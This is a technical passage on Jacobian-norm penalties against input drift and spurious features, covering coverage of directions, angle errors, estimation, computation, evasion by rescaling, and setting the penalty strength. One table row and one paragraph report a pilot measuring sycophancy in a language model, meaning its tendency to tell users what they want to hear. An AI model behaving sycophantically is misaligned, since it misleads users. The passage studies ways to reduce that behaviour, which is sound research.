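Suppose v = (1, 0.5), and inputs at deployment move only along the second coordinate, with a mean square of 1. The drift is the square of the second weight, which is 0.25 without a penalty. Penalising the second coordinate with λ = 10 divides its weight by 21 and lowers the drift to about 0.0006. Penalising the first coordinate instead leaves the drift at 0.25, even with λ = 1,000,000.

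In general, let M = E[ΔΔᵀ] describe how inputs move at deployment, so that the drift is wᵀMw. As λ grows, w approaches the part of v that lies outside the directions in S. The drift therefore goes to zero for every v among the deployment directions only if S penalises all of those directions. If S misses one, some v keeps a positive drift however large λ is. To first order, the penalty's gradient does not reduce sensitivity along a missed direction, so any such reduction has to come from the task loss.

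Low drift in a few test cases doesn't rule out an omission from S. In Rajput's example with a deliberately incomplete S, the drift vanished for four choices of v but stayed at its predicted floor for a fifth.

### The case for a uniform penalty as the default

A uniform penalty, S = I, covers every direction, so it divides every weight by 1 + 2λ and the drift by (1 + 2λ)², whatever the deployment directions are. Under any other S that penalises all the deployment directions, however lightly, the drift also falls to zero as λ grows. It eventually falls in proportion to 1/λ², so the drifts under two such penalties differ only by a constant factor, though that factor can be large. If a direction has a hundredth of the penalty weight, λ must be a hundred times larger to reach the same drift.

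Rajput therefore recommends a uniform penalty when the deployment directions are unknown and a targeted one when they are known. The uniform penalty requires no estimate of the directions and no change to the architecture. Rajput gives the same advice in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, with a cap on the penalty so that it cannot outweigh the task objective.

In his experiments, training with some form of penalty beat training without one on all fifteen main measures, across seven domains, but only three of those comparisons used a uniform penalty. The uniform penalty raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 82.9% to 87.2%, and accuracy under the worst shift in a set of chest X-rays from 62.5% to 69.2%. It also cut the error of a model of molecular properties from 52.1 to 41.5 when atom positions were noisy. On the same X-rays, however, virtual adversarial training,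 which penalises sensitivity in the direction where each prediction is most sensitive, reached 81.7%.

In two other tasks, the uniform penalty did worse than no penalty. When something covered much of a person in a photograph, accuracy at locating body joints fell from 34.0% to 28.0%. On rare objects in street scenes, a segmentation score fell from 21.3% to 19.0%, although the spread between seeds is almost as large as the difference. Rajput explains the first result by noting that covering part of an image is not the additive movement his theorem assumes. This is a fair defense of the theorem, but a developer who doesn't know the deployment directions may not know whether the movement will be additive either.

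#### Why this does not contradict the failures on shortcuts

The theorem covers label-preserving changes but not changes in spurious correlations. This limit matters in the example above, where a uniform penalty with λ = 10 shrinks the weights from (1, 0.5) to (0.048, 0.024). The drift falls by a factor of 441, but the spurious weight is still half the core weight, so a classifier's decisions stay the same. This fits the ColorMNIST experiment of Pal and colleagues, in which uniform noise left accuracy near 10% after the colours reversed.

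The model doesn't account for amplitude, because the term ½‖w − v‖² pulls equally hard in every direction. Real inputs can be even less favourable, since a spurious feature with a larger amplitude than the core one would gain relative to it. A uniform default is therefore sensible for a developer worried about sensor noise, but it gives poor protection against a misleading background.

The same arithmetic limits the theorem even for label-preserving noise. If all the weights shrink by the same factor, the noise moves the score less, but the score is also closer to zero, so a linear classifier makes as many mistakes as before. The accuracy gains in Rajput's networks must come from something outside the linear model, such as a change in which features the network learns.

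### Penalising a direction at the wrong angle

For spurious features, a slightly wrong direction can matter more than a missing one. Suppose the weights are again (1, 0.5), now on a core and a spurious input of equal amplitude, and the penalised direction lies at an angle θ from the spurious axis. An infinitely strong penalty removes all the weight along that direction. The remaining weight is perpendicular to it, so it lies at an angle θ from the core axis, and the ratio of spurious to core weight has size tan θ.

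| Angle θ | Size of the ratio | Weights if the direction leans towards the core feature | Weights if it leans the other way |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0° | 0.00 | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 10° | 0.18 | (0.88, −0.16) | (1.06, 0.19) |
| 20° | 0.36 | (0.72, −0.26) | (1.04, 0.38) |
| 30° | 0.58 | (0.53, −0.31) | (0.97, 0.56) |
| 45° | 1.00 | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.75, 0.75) |

The ratio without a penalty is 0.5. With an error of 10 degrees, the penalty still improves the ratio a lot, but with an error of 30 degrees, the ratio is worse than with no penalty. The break-even error is about 27 degrees, where tan θ = 0.5.

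The final ratio depends on the angle, not the original weights. If the spurious weight had started at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the break-even angle would be just under 6 degrees. A developer correcting mild reliance therefore needs a more accurate direction than one correcting heavy reliance.

A weaker penalty can be safer. If the direction leans 30 degrees towards the core feature, λ = 0.81 brings the spurious weight to zero and leaves 0.71 on the core feature. A stronger penalty pushes the spurious weight past zero, so the model predicts against the spurious feature. If the direction leans 30 degrees the other way, every increase in λ raises the model's reliance on the spurious feature relative to the core feature.

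#### Where the lean comes from

Estimated directions tend to lean towards the core feature because the two features are correlated in the training data. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that a classifier trained to detect one concept will also use features correlated with it, which can make removing the concept counterproductive. *Navigating Neural Space* found that vectors made from averages match the true direction better than classifier weights do. Correlation still affects these vectors, though. If the core and spurious features have equal amplitude and a correlation of r, the difference between the average inputs with and without the spurious feature points along (r, 1), at an angle of arctan r from the spurious axis. At the Waterbirds correlation of 0.87, that angle is 41 degrees, well past break-even in the example.

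The remedy is to compute the difference, water background minus land background, separately for waterbirds and landbirds, then average the two results. This needs some images from the minority groups. Artificial pairs don't need this correction, because both images in a pair have the same core feature.

The cosine similarities that Dreyer and colleagues measured correspond to angles below 26 degrees for averaged vectors and above 53 degrees for classifier vectors. These angles can't be compared directly with the table, because a hidden layer has many dimensions and much of the error may lie along features the model doesn't use.

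Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, another single-author preprint, tested the effect of penalising the wrong direction in a small network with two inputs. One input was a stable signal, and the other predicted the label in training but drifted steadily afterwards. Landers penalised the derivative along the drifting input and measured the variance of the loss over the deployment period. Rotating the penalised direction by 20 degrees multiplied this variance by 1.39, leaving it far below the variance with no penalty. Penalising the stable input instead of the drifting one multiplied it by 29.6. Elsewhere in the study, the variance with no penalty was about 14 times that with the correct direction, so if the two comparisons used similar settings, penalising the stable input was worse than using no penalty.

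Rajput reports a similar case in which the task was to recognise when two pieces of code do the same thing. A network trained with no penalty kept 83% of its accuracy after the variables were renamed. It kept 94% with a penalty on the variable names, and 74% with a penalty on the parts of the code that carry the answer. Each figure comes from a single seed.

### Tests with known directions

Rajput also built image tests in which he knew the correct directions. He added strong noise along 16 directions to Fashion-MNIST and then to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Two rows of the table use hard projection, which freezes the chosen directions instead of penalizing them in the loss. The third uses a penalty that a developer could train with in practice. All figures are accuracies under the noise, averaged over five seeds.

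| Test | No penalty | Wrong directions | Uniform | Correct directions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fashion-MNIST, hard projection | 39.9% | 44.1% | 65.5% | 75.8% |
| SVHN, hard projection | 24.2% | 26.6% | 35.8% | 74.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, trainable penalty | 44.0% | 61.8% | 61.6% | 64.6% |

The projection results follow the order that the theorem predicts. On SVHN, using the known directions improved the result by 38 points over treating all directions alike. But Rajput gave the method the true directions and enforced them exactly, so these rows show how much coverage helps under ideal conditions. They do not come from training with a Jacobian penalty.

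The trainable penalty improved accuracy by about 20 points, but penalising the wrong directions worked nearly as well as penalising the correct ones, and the difference is well within the variation between seeds. Drift along the noisy directions fell to 21% of its original level with the correct penalty and to 19% with the wrong one. In the linear model, the wrong penalty should have left this drift unchanged.

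At Rajput's standard setting of λ = 2, the correct penalty did not give less drift than the uniform one. It did so only from about λ = 32, and the wrong penalty was still competitive at λ = 128. A plausible reason is that a convolutional network applies the same filters all over the image, so making them less sensitive to one pattern makes them less sensitive to many. If so, a wrong S does less harm in such networks than the linear model suggests, and a correct S helps less.

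Estimating the directions instead of supplying them made little difference in this easy case. Hard projection with estimated directions reached 76.2% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 67.7% for the uniform version. The average cosine between estimated and true directions was 0.988, an angle of about 9 degrees.

#### Where the targeted penalty lost

On less artificial tasks, Rajput's targeted penalty, which he calls matched, often lost to something simpler:

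| Task | Measure | Matched penalty | Better alternative |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Office-31, product photos to camera photos | Accuracy, nearest neighbours | 64.5% | No penalty, 67.2% |
| Whisper, speech recognition | Word error rate | 14.6% | Second run without a penalty, 13.9% |
| NYU Depth, estimating distances | Relative error | 0.215 | Wrong directions, 0.211 |
| CIFAR-10 under adversarial attack | Accuracy | 16.6% | Adversarial training, 44.6% |
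| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | Rate of sycophantic answers | 13.5% | Uniform penalty, 5.8% |

The Whisper result counts among Rajput's fifteen improvements because it is compared with the original baseline, which had an error rate of 23.3%. But training again on the same data with no penalty lowered the error further than the penalty did, so the improvement is weak evidence that the penalty helps. On NYU Depth, all the penalised models also trained with the same changes of lighting and colour, which probably caused most of the improvement.

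The last row comes from a small pilot on sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The matched penalty, which acted on directions associated with the style of an answer, lowered the sycophancy rate from 38.5% to 13.5%. The uniform penalty lowered it further and also did better on multiple-choice questions about truthfulness, scoring 0.65 against 0.55. The pilot used only one model and 240 preference pairs, so it cannot establish which penalty is better, but it gives developers a reason to include a uniform penalty as a comparison.

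### Adding a weak uniform penalty

If S may be incomplete, a developer can penalise the estimated directions strongly and all others weakly. The combined matrix then covers every direction, and most of the penalty still applies where the developer expects movement. Landers tried this on readings from 16 gas sensors that aged over three years, using a network with 128 inputs to identify five gases. Landers estimated four drift directions from the first five batches, chose the penalty strengths on those batches, and tested the frozen network on the last five.

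| Directions penalised | Deployment loss | Variance of the loss between batches | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2.15 | 0.65 | 57.6% |
| Four random directions | 2.12 | 0.62 | 57.4% |
| Four estimated directions | 1.24 | 0.34 | 68.0% |
| All, equally | 1.27 | 0.02 | 50.3% |
| Four estimated, others at 0.1% of the strength | 0.99 | 0.18 | 66.0% |
| Four estimated, others at 3% of the strength | 0.97 | 0.04 | 60.0% |

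Omitting directions raised the loss substantially here. With one estimated direction, the loss was 2.16, no better than with no penalty. It fell to 1.45 with two directions, 1.33 with three and 1.24 with four. Adding the weakest uniform term lowered the loss further in all ten seeds but also lowered accuracy by two points. The fully uniform penalty made the loss very steady but lowered accuracy by seven points compared with no penalty, which is further evidence against using it without checking performance on the task.

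The method did less well on an air-quality dataset. The directions that Landers estimated before deployment were up to 59 degrees from those calculated afterwards, hardly better than random directions, which were up to 66 degrees away. Using the early estimate in the penalty therefore barely reduced the mean squared error, from 0.449 with no penalty to 0.445. Using random directions raised it to 0.460.

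### Checking the gap between eigenvalues

A developer can detect some unreliable estimates before training by averaging ΔΔᵀ over the available displacements and listing the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. If the penalty will cover the top r directions, the developer compares eigenvalue r with eigenvalue r + 1. Rajput advises against trusting the estimated subspace when their ratio is close to 1. The ratio was about 1.00 on Office-31, where the matched penalty did worse than no penalty.

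The same sampling error turns the top direction further when the gap between the eigenvalues is smaller. Suppose the error adds 0.05 to both off-diagonal entries of a two-by-two matrix. If the true eigenvalues are 2 and 1, the top direction turns by about 3 degrees. If they are 1.05 and 1, it turns by about 32 degrees, which is past break-even in the angle example.

The ratio alone ignores the size of the sampling error. Rajput (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Matching Principle?*, therefore divides a bound on that error by the difference between the two eigenvalues:

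τ = error in the estimated matrix / (eigenvalue r − eigenvalue r + 1).

In the two cases above, τ is 0.05 and 1. When τ is below 0.5, he proves that the extra drift from using estimated directions is at most proportional to τ², provided v lies within the true top directions. His rule is to penalise the estimated directions when τ is small, use a uniform penalty when τ is large, and blend the two for values in between.

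The theoretical error bound was far too pessimistic on real data. A practical substitute is to split the displacements into halves, estimate the matrix from each, and take the largest singular value of the difference. Rajput used the smaller of this number and the value given by a less strict formula. He trusted the directions fully up to τ = 1 and not at all from τ = 8. He chose these cut-offs on Fashion-MNIST, and both lie outside the range the theorem covers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee them and they are only a starting point for tuning.

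He tested the rule by projecting directions out of fixed representations and fitting a linear classifier to what remained. For small rotations of Fashion-MNIST images, both the rule and always projecting did better than not projecting at all six sample sizes. For recordings of human activity from phone sensors, the rule did better than always projecting at all six sizes, but better than not projecting at only three. When the rule rejected the directions, it left the representation unchanged, so the result supports being cautious about poor estimates but doesn't support falling back on a uniform penalty.

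Rajput attributes the failure on the activity data to an overlap between nuisance and task directions. An eigenvalue gap cannot reveal this overlap, because a precisely estimated direction can still contain part of the core feature. Landers avoided the problem on the air-quality data by first removing the direction that best predicted the target. That works for sensor drift but not for a shortcut, which also predicts the label and would disappear from S along with the core feature.

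For a shortcut, a developer can take pairs of inputs that differ only in the core feature and measure the share of the difference's squared length that lies in the penalised directions. In the angle example this share is sin²θ, which is 3% at 10 degrees and 20% at the break-even angle.

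## Computing the penalty and stopping the network from evading it

At four bytes per entry, the Jacobian of a ResNet-50 encoder takes up about 1.2 gigabytes for each photograph, so training has to estimate its norm without storing the full matrix. Even with an accurate estimate, the network can lower the penalty without relying any less on the spurious feature, either by shrinking the whole representation or by becoming flat at the training inputs while staying steep between them.

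### Computing the penalty without storing J

Automatic differentiation software calculates a network's derivatives with two basic operations. A backward pass takes a vector v with one entry per feature and returns vᵀJ, a weighted sum of the rows of J. A forward-mode pass takes an input direction u and returns the Jacobian-vector product Ju. Each takes a small multiple of the compute needed to evaluate the network once. Training then requires differentiating the result again, as in double backpropagation.

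The exact penalty needs one backward pass per output, which means ten passes for ten class scores but 2,048 for ResNet-50's representation. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, replace these passes with random projections of the output. If the map has m outputs and v is a random vector of length one, the average of vvᵀ is I/m, so

‖J‖²_F = m × E‖vᵀJ‖².

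With K projections per image, the calculation for a batch of B images is:

```
z = encoder(x)                        # B rows of m features
penalty = 0
repeat K times:
    v = B rows of m standard normal values
    divide each row of v by its length
    g = gradient of sum(z * v) with respect to x
    penalty = penalty + m * sum(g * g) / (K * B)
loss = task_loss + lambda * penalty
```

The paper's algorithm includes the factor m, the number of features in the representation, but one of its formulas omits it. Using that formula with a 2,048-feature representation makes the penalty 2,048 times too weak.

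The estimate is right on average but noisy for a single image. If v is Gaussian and not rescaled to length one, the factor m drops out and the standard deviation is at most 141% of the true value. It reaches that limit when the representation can move in only one direction. Averaging over 100 images with similar norms reduces the error to about 14%. In the experiments of Hoffman and colleagues, a single projection with batches of 100 gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact method. Adding the penalty made training take about 1.3 times as long for a small digit classifier and about twice as long for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) also reports no loss of accuracy from projecting.

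Jukić and Šnajder use the same estimator for JacHess but penalise the norm itself instead of its square. The square root of a noisy estimate is too low on average, by 20% in the one-direction case with a single projection. They report that regularising on as many unlabelled texts as training examples, including the Hessian terms, multiplied Llama 2's training time by 3.2. They estimate a factor of 1.22 with a tenth as many texts.

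#### Projecting the input, and penalising one direction

Random vectors can also be applied at the input. If u is Gaussian with covariance I, then E‖Ju‖² = ‖J‖²_F, and each sample needs one forward-mode pass. The estimate's variance is the same as with Gaussian vectors at the output. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) points out that these vectors lie in the same space as the input, so a developer can remove a direction from u. The paper removes the direction of the input x. Removing an estimated core direction in the same way would exempt the core feature from an otherwise uniform penalty.

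For a targeted penalty on one direction u, a single Jacobian-vector product gives ‖Ju‖² exactly, so there is no need to estimate it with random projections of the output. With several directions, the developer can multiply each by the square root of its weight c and add them together with random signs, as RR-ClArC does with class scores. The squared norm of one Jacobian-vector product per step then estimates c₁‖Ju₁‖² + c₂‖Ju₂‖² + ….

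#### Finite differences and noise matching

A finite difference replaces the derivative with (φ(x + hu) − φ(x))/h, which needs only one more forward pass through the encoder. Curvature in the encoder makes the estimate less accurate when the step h is large, and dividing by a very small h magnifies rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding two outputs slightly above 1 can change the quotient by up to 0.12 when h is one millionth. If the network uses dropout, both passes must switch off the same units, or the difference will be large even without a perturbation.

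*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses backward passes instead of finite differences for an image generator with several Jacobians. Finite differences would have required a separate step size for each Jacobian and several evaluations per sampled direction.

Noise matching uses the drift identity: it averages the squared difference between clean and noisy representations and divides by σ². Scarvelis and Solomon (2024), in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, found that one noise sample per training step was enough in their applications. They state the error only as O(σ²), the same order as the quantity being estimated. Rajput's bounds of σ³ or σ⁴ justify the division by σ².

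| Method | Extra passes per image | Source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Jacobian | One backward pass per output | None |
| Output projection | One backward pass per sample | Random sampling |
| Input projection | One forward-mode pass per sample | Random sampling |
| One chosen direction | One forward-mode pass | None |
| Finite difference | One evaluation per direction | Curvature and rounding |
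| Noise matching | One evaluation per sample | Random sampling, curvature and rounding |

The layer-wise penalty that Martnishn uses avoids these passes, because it needs only the weights and the activation slopes from the ordinary evaluation. But it contains no input direction, so it cannot target a spurious feature. Hoffman and colleagues also argue that penalising each layer restricts a network more than penalising the whole map, and cite reports that layer-wise penalties reduced accuracy on clean data.

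### Representation, class scores or loss

A penalty on the representation limits every feature the encoder produces, including those the current head ignores. It therefore also protects any head later fitted to the same encoder, whereas a penalty on the logits protects only the current head. For example, if two features both equal the spurious variable t and the head subtracts one from the other, the logits do not respond to t, but a new head could still use t through either feature.

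Penalties applied after the logits weaken as predictions become confident. Consider a two-class network with one logit and let p be the probability it gives the correct class. Each penalty below equals the squared derivative of the logit times a multiplier:

| Quantity penalised | Multiplier at p = 0.5 | Multiplier at p = 0.99 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logit | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.0625 | 0.0001 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.25 | 0.0001 |

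This is a serious weakness for spurious features, because a network that relies on one is usually right and confident on most training images, so a penalty on the probability or the loss hardly restrains it there. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* found it somewhat better to penalise logits than probabilities on MNIST with 2,000 training images. In Martnishn's experiments, a penalty on the gradient of the loss raised average accuracy by only 0.09 points. Neither comparison involved a spurious feature.

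In language models, Jukić and Šnajder found that regularising the representations at every layer with equal strength gave average scores 0.9 to 3.2 points higher than regularising only the logits. This is again a result about general accuracy. For spurious features, the main reason to penalise the representation is that the encoder is reused.

### Frobenius, spectral and nuclear norms

The spectral norm of J is its largest singular value, and the nuclear norm is the sum of its singular values. Suppose one encoder responds to two perpendicular directions at rate 1, and another responds to a single direction at rate 1.41. Both have a squared Frobenius norm of 2, but their nuclear norms are 2 and 1.41. A nuclear penalty therefore favours encoders with few active directions. For a predictor with a single output, J has only one singular value, so the three norms are equal.

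A small extension of the direct-influence example shows what each norm does to a spurious feature. The input is again (s, bn), where n has amplitude b, but the linear encoder now has two outputs, trained to reproduce s and 0.5n. Without a penalty, the reliance is 1.00 on s and 0.50 on n. With λ = 1, minimising the squared error plus each penalty gives:

| Amplitude of n | Squared Frobenius: s, n | Spectral: s, n | Nuclear: s, n |
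|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 0.50, 0.04 | 0.60, 0.18 | 0.50, 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.33 |

The spectral penalty acts only on the largest singular value. When b is 1 or 3, that value belongs to the core feature, so the penalty halves reliance on s and leaves n untouched. The nuclear penalty does best in all three rows and removes n in two of them. But it removes any feature whose coefficient times amplitude is at most λ/2, so it would also remove a core feature that weak. At b = 3, it still raises the ratio of n to s from 0.50 to 0.67.

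Computing the nuclear norm directly requires the full Jacobian and its singular values. Scarvelis and Solomon avoid this by splitting the network f into an inner part h and an outer part g. They prove that minimising a loss plus η times the nuclear norm of f's Jacobian gives the same minimum as minimising the loss plus

(η/2)(‖J_g‖²_F + ‖J_h‖²_F).

The theorem allows any smooth functions and any number of inner features, so it holds only approximately for a network of fixed size. With noise matching, computing the two terms takes as little as one extra evaluation each of g and h.

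They tested the penalty on image denoising and on an autoencoder for CelebA, but did not measure reliance on spurious features. In the autoencoder, moving the code along the first singular direction changed a portrait's tint, and along the second, the facial expression. This result comes from one training image, but it is consistent with the linear example, in which a large and simple feature survives a nuclear norm penalty. Penalizing the norm of J therefore does not remove the need to choose which direction to penalize.

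### Evading the penalty by rescaling

Multiplying the encoder's output by 0.1 and the head's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but it reduces each entry of J to a tenth of its value and the squared penalty to 1%. This evades uniform and targeted penalties equally well. Gradient descent can shrink the encoder's output gradually, because the head can compensate for each small reduction. The penalty may therefore fall only because the features have become smaller.

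A contractive autoencoder prevents this by tying the decoder's weights to the encoder's. A classifier's head has a different shape from the encoder, so its weights can't be tied in this way, but other remedies are available.

Standardising each feature to variance one across the training images cancels any rescaling of the encoder. The penalty must apply to the standardised values before any layer with a learned scale, because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking that scale. Dividing each representation by its own length is easier to evade, because the encoder can add one large constant feature so that the division shrinks the differences between images in all the other features.

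Spectral normalisation, one of the regularisers Martnishn compares, divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value. A linear head normalised this way cannot amplify the representation, so the encoder has to keep its features large enough to separate the classes. The cap also limits how confident the predictions can become.

**Penalising the whole predictor.** Dividing the encoder's output by ten and multiplying the head's weights by ten leaves the Jacobian of the logits unchanged, so the network cannot evade a penalty on that Jacobian this way. It can still shrink the logits without changing which class scores highest, although cross-entropy loss discourages this because smaller logits make correct predictions less confident. Hoffman and colleagues cut the logit Jacobian's norm from 32.9 to 1.1 on MNIST while accuracy stayed near 99%. Accuracy on USPS, another collection of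 digits, rose only from 80.4% to 81.3%. Weight decay transferred better, reaching 83.3% on USPS despite a higher norm of 4.6.

**Penalising both parts.** Scarvelis and Solomon's sum discourages rescaling directly. If the encoder and head each have a Jacobian norm of 1, half the sum of squares is 1. Rescaling the norms to 0.1 and 10 raises it to (0.01 + 100)/2, or about 50. For a linear head, the second term is ordinary weight decay, so many training set-ups already include a version of this remedy. The strength of the decay matters, because the best rescaling reduces λA² + μB² to 2√(λμ)AB, where A and B are the norms of the encoder and head, and μ is the weight decay. If μ is a hundred times smaller than λ, this minimum is ten times smaller than with μ = λ. A targeted version would restrict the encoder's term to the spurious direction and keep the full term for the head, though the theorem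 doesn't cover that case.

#### The ratio penalty

Timilsina and colleagues divide out the scale instead. Their generator turns a content code c and a style code s into an image, so their Jacobians run from codes to pixels, the reverse of an encoder's. To make content and style change the image in perpendicular directions, they penalise

‖J_sᵀJ_c‖²_F / (‖J_c‖²_F ‖J_s‖²_F + ε).

The ratio is at most 1 and hardly changes when both Jacobians shrink, as long as ε is much smaller than the product it is added to. On animal photographs, the generator trained without this term turned a tiger into a leopard when only the pose was meant to change, while the generator trained with it kept the animal the same.

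The ratio is estimated from K random vectors. If K = 1 and every term uses the same vector, the numerator equals the product in the denominator for any pair of Jacobians. The estimate is then always about 1 and provides no useful gradient for training. This penalty, unlike the Frobenius estimator, therefore needs several vectors per image.

A simpler penalty could be the ratio ‖Ju‖²/‖Jw‖², where u is the spurious direction and w a core one. Multiplying the encoder's output by 0.1 leaves this ratio unchanged. Dividing by the full norm ‖J‖²_F instead would be less safe, because the encoder could lower the ratio by becoming more sensitive to irrelevant noise. An encoder that represents background and bird along perpendicular directions is still sensitive to the background, and the head can still use it.

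### Flatness only at the training data

None of these remedies helps if the encoder is flat at every training input and steep in between, as in the earlier example of ponds and forests. Suppose a spurious feature t is −1 for images without a timestamp and +1 for images with one, and the encoder computes tanh(kt). The slope at both values of t is k(1 − tanh²k). Raising k from 1 to 5 reduces this slope from 0.42 to about 0.0009 and the squared penalty by a factor of more than 200,000, but increases the difference between the two outputs from 1.52 to 2.00.

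The penalty can push training in the wrong direction. The slope at the data is greatest at k ≈ 0.77. Gradient descent on the penalty reduces k and the reliance on the timestamp when k is below that value, but increases k and makes the encoder more like a switch when k is above it. The result therefore depends on how far the network has already learned the shortcut when the penalty starts to act.

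Larger perturbations reveal the difference. This table shows how far the output moves when t starts at 1 and moves towards −1:

| Step in t | Output change, k = 1 | Output change, k = 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 2.00 |

Steps of up to a quarter of the gap make the k = 5 encoder look much safer than the other encoder, even though it relies more on the timestamp. Gaussian noise on t with a standard deviation of 0.5 crosses the midpoint in only 2.3% of samples. Noise spread over all 150,528 pixel values is far less efficient still, because typically only about 1/388 of its length lies along any one direction.

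### Gradient penalties against finite perturbations

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, compared the two approaches on real networks. They trained some networks with the masks and gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, and others to classify correctly after finite changes to the masked pixels.

A toy task with two inputs reproduced the flatness problem. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the decision boundary was vertical at every training point, as it should be if the second input has no influence, but it curved between the points. Strong weight decay straightened it. Training against finite perturbations gave a nearly vertical boundary without any weight decay.

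Two theorems about Gaussian processes (a family of smooth random functions) with two inputs give a partial explanation. Even if the derivative along the spurious input is zero at the training points, the function can still change along that input, and this change shrinks only as the whole function becomes smoother. With perturbation training, an upper bound on the change also shrinks as the perturbations cover more of the input range. The theorems don't apply directly to neural networks, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

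The table gives accuracy on the worst group, averaged over three seeds, for three kinds of perturbation. The first adds Gaussian noise to the marked pixels. The second, projected gradient descent (PGD), searches for the change that most increases the loss. The third uses interval bounds to calculate the range of outputs for all allowed changes at once, which works well only in small networks.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
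|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| PGD | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

This Decoy-MNIST is harder than the version with a small grey square because a decoy that reveals the label fills half of each image and changes sides at random. The leaf test replaces the background with a constant colour. In the lesion data, coloured patches appear on half of the non-cancerous images and none of the cancerous ones.

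PGD beat the gradient penalty on all three datasets, by 4 to 10 points. On the leaf dataset, PGD alone was also 1.8 points better than PGD with the gradient penalty, although Heo and colleagues say that the combined methods beat their components on every dataset. On the lesion dataset, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on non-cancerous images without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered it on cancerous images from 79.6% to 63.2%. With PGD added, the accuracies were 69.6% and 70.4%, respectively.

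Combining the gradient penalty with interval bounds gave a large gain on Decoy-MNIST because the two methods changed the network in different ways. The median gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with interval bounds, nearly 3,000 times larger. Relative to the gradient on the digit, however, the decoy gradient was 0.26 with the penalty and only 0.05 with interval bounds. The gradient penalty had mostly made the network less sensitive to everything, while interval bounds had shifted sensitivity towards the digit without removing it from the decoy. The combination did both. A developer who monitored only the absolute gradient on the decoy would have misjudged the two methods.

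On a six-class subset of ImageNet with a pretrained ResNet-18, the gradient penalty lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, while combining it with PGD lowered accuracy to 94.6%. A measure of how much more the network responds to core regions than to irrelevant ones rose from 47.9 to 52.5 with the gradient penalty and to 65.0 with the combination.

Finite perturbations can do worse than the derivative penalty. Dreyer and colleagues found this when they compared the penalty with adding the artefact's direction to the activations, perhaps because the response above the frozen layers is closer to linear.

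#### Why independent pixel noise does so little

A linear example from the same paper explains the poor results for Gaussian noise. Each of D irrelevant features equals the label exactly, and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The best predictor then gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, this weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature but 0.02 for 392 (half the pixels of a digit image), because the predictor averages the irrelevant features and their independent noise cancels.

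If all the irrelevant features move together by one shared random amount, averaging no longer cancels the noise. The relevant weight is then K/(K + 1), or 0.91, for any D. Replacing an entire background resembles this shared change more than adding speckle to each of its pixels does.

### Choosing the perturbation size

The perturbation should be as large as the change that will occur in use. For sensor noise, it should match the sensor's noise level, and a derivative penalty is usually a good approximation. For a feature with two values, such as a timestamp, it should be a full swap between the values, which the paired-input penalty applies automatically. For brightness or stain intensity, the developer should draw sizes from the whole range expected in use.

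Penalising only the full swap has a gap of its own. An encoder that computes 1 − t² gives the same output at t = −1 and t = 1 but a different one at t = 0, so it would respond to a half-faded timestamp. Where intermediate values can occur, the developer can draw s uniformly between 0 and 1 for each pair and penalise

‖J(x + sΔ)Δ‖², with Δ = x′ − x.

This still takes one Jacobian-vector product per pair. The full change φ(x′) − φ(x) is the average of J(x + sΔ)Δ over s, so its squared length cannot exceed the average penalty. In the tanh example, the average penalty rises from 2.5 at k = 1 to 13.3 at k = 5, so training now pushes k down. Blends of two photographs look unnatural, but the penalty needs no labels for them. The penalty still needs protection against rescaling, because scaling down the encoder's output lowers it too.

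## Setting the strength without suppressing the label signal

A penalty with the right directions, perturbation size and protection against rescaling can still do harm if its strength λ is wrong. If λ is too small, the network keeps its shortcut. If λ is too large, the network also loses features that determine the label. The safe range depends largely on whether the spurious feature adds information in training.

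### Why the task loss resists the penalty

Suppose y = s + ρn in the training data, where the core feature s and the spurious feature n are independent and each has variance 1 and amplitude 1. A penalty on n alone doesn't affect the weight on s. The weight w on n minimises

(ρ − w)² + λw²,

so w = ρ/(1 + λ). The task loss pulls w towards ρ, and the penalty pulls it towards zero. The price is a rise in training error of ρ²λ²/(1 + λ)².

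A small penalty reduces reliance on n with little increase in task error, because the error is at its minimum at w = ρ and hardly changes nearby. With λ = 0.1, reliance falls by 9% and the error rises by less than 1% of ρ². With λ = 1, reliance halves and the error rises by 25% of ρ². With λ = 10, reliance falls by 91% and the error rises by 83% of ρ².

If n adds no information about the label once s is known, a network that has fully learned s can ignore n without losing accuracy. The only limit on λ is then how accurately the penalised directions match changes in n. The label loss and the penalty can still conflict during training if the network learns n first, because it then has to stop relying on n before it has learned s.

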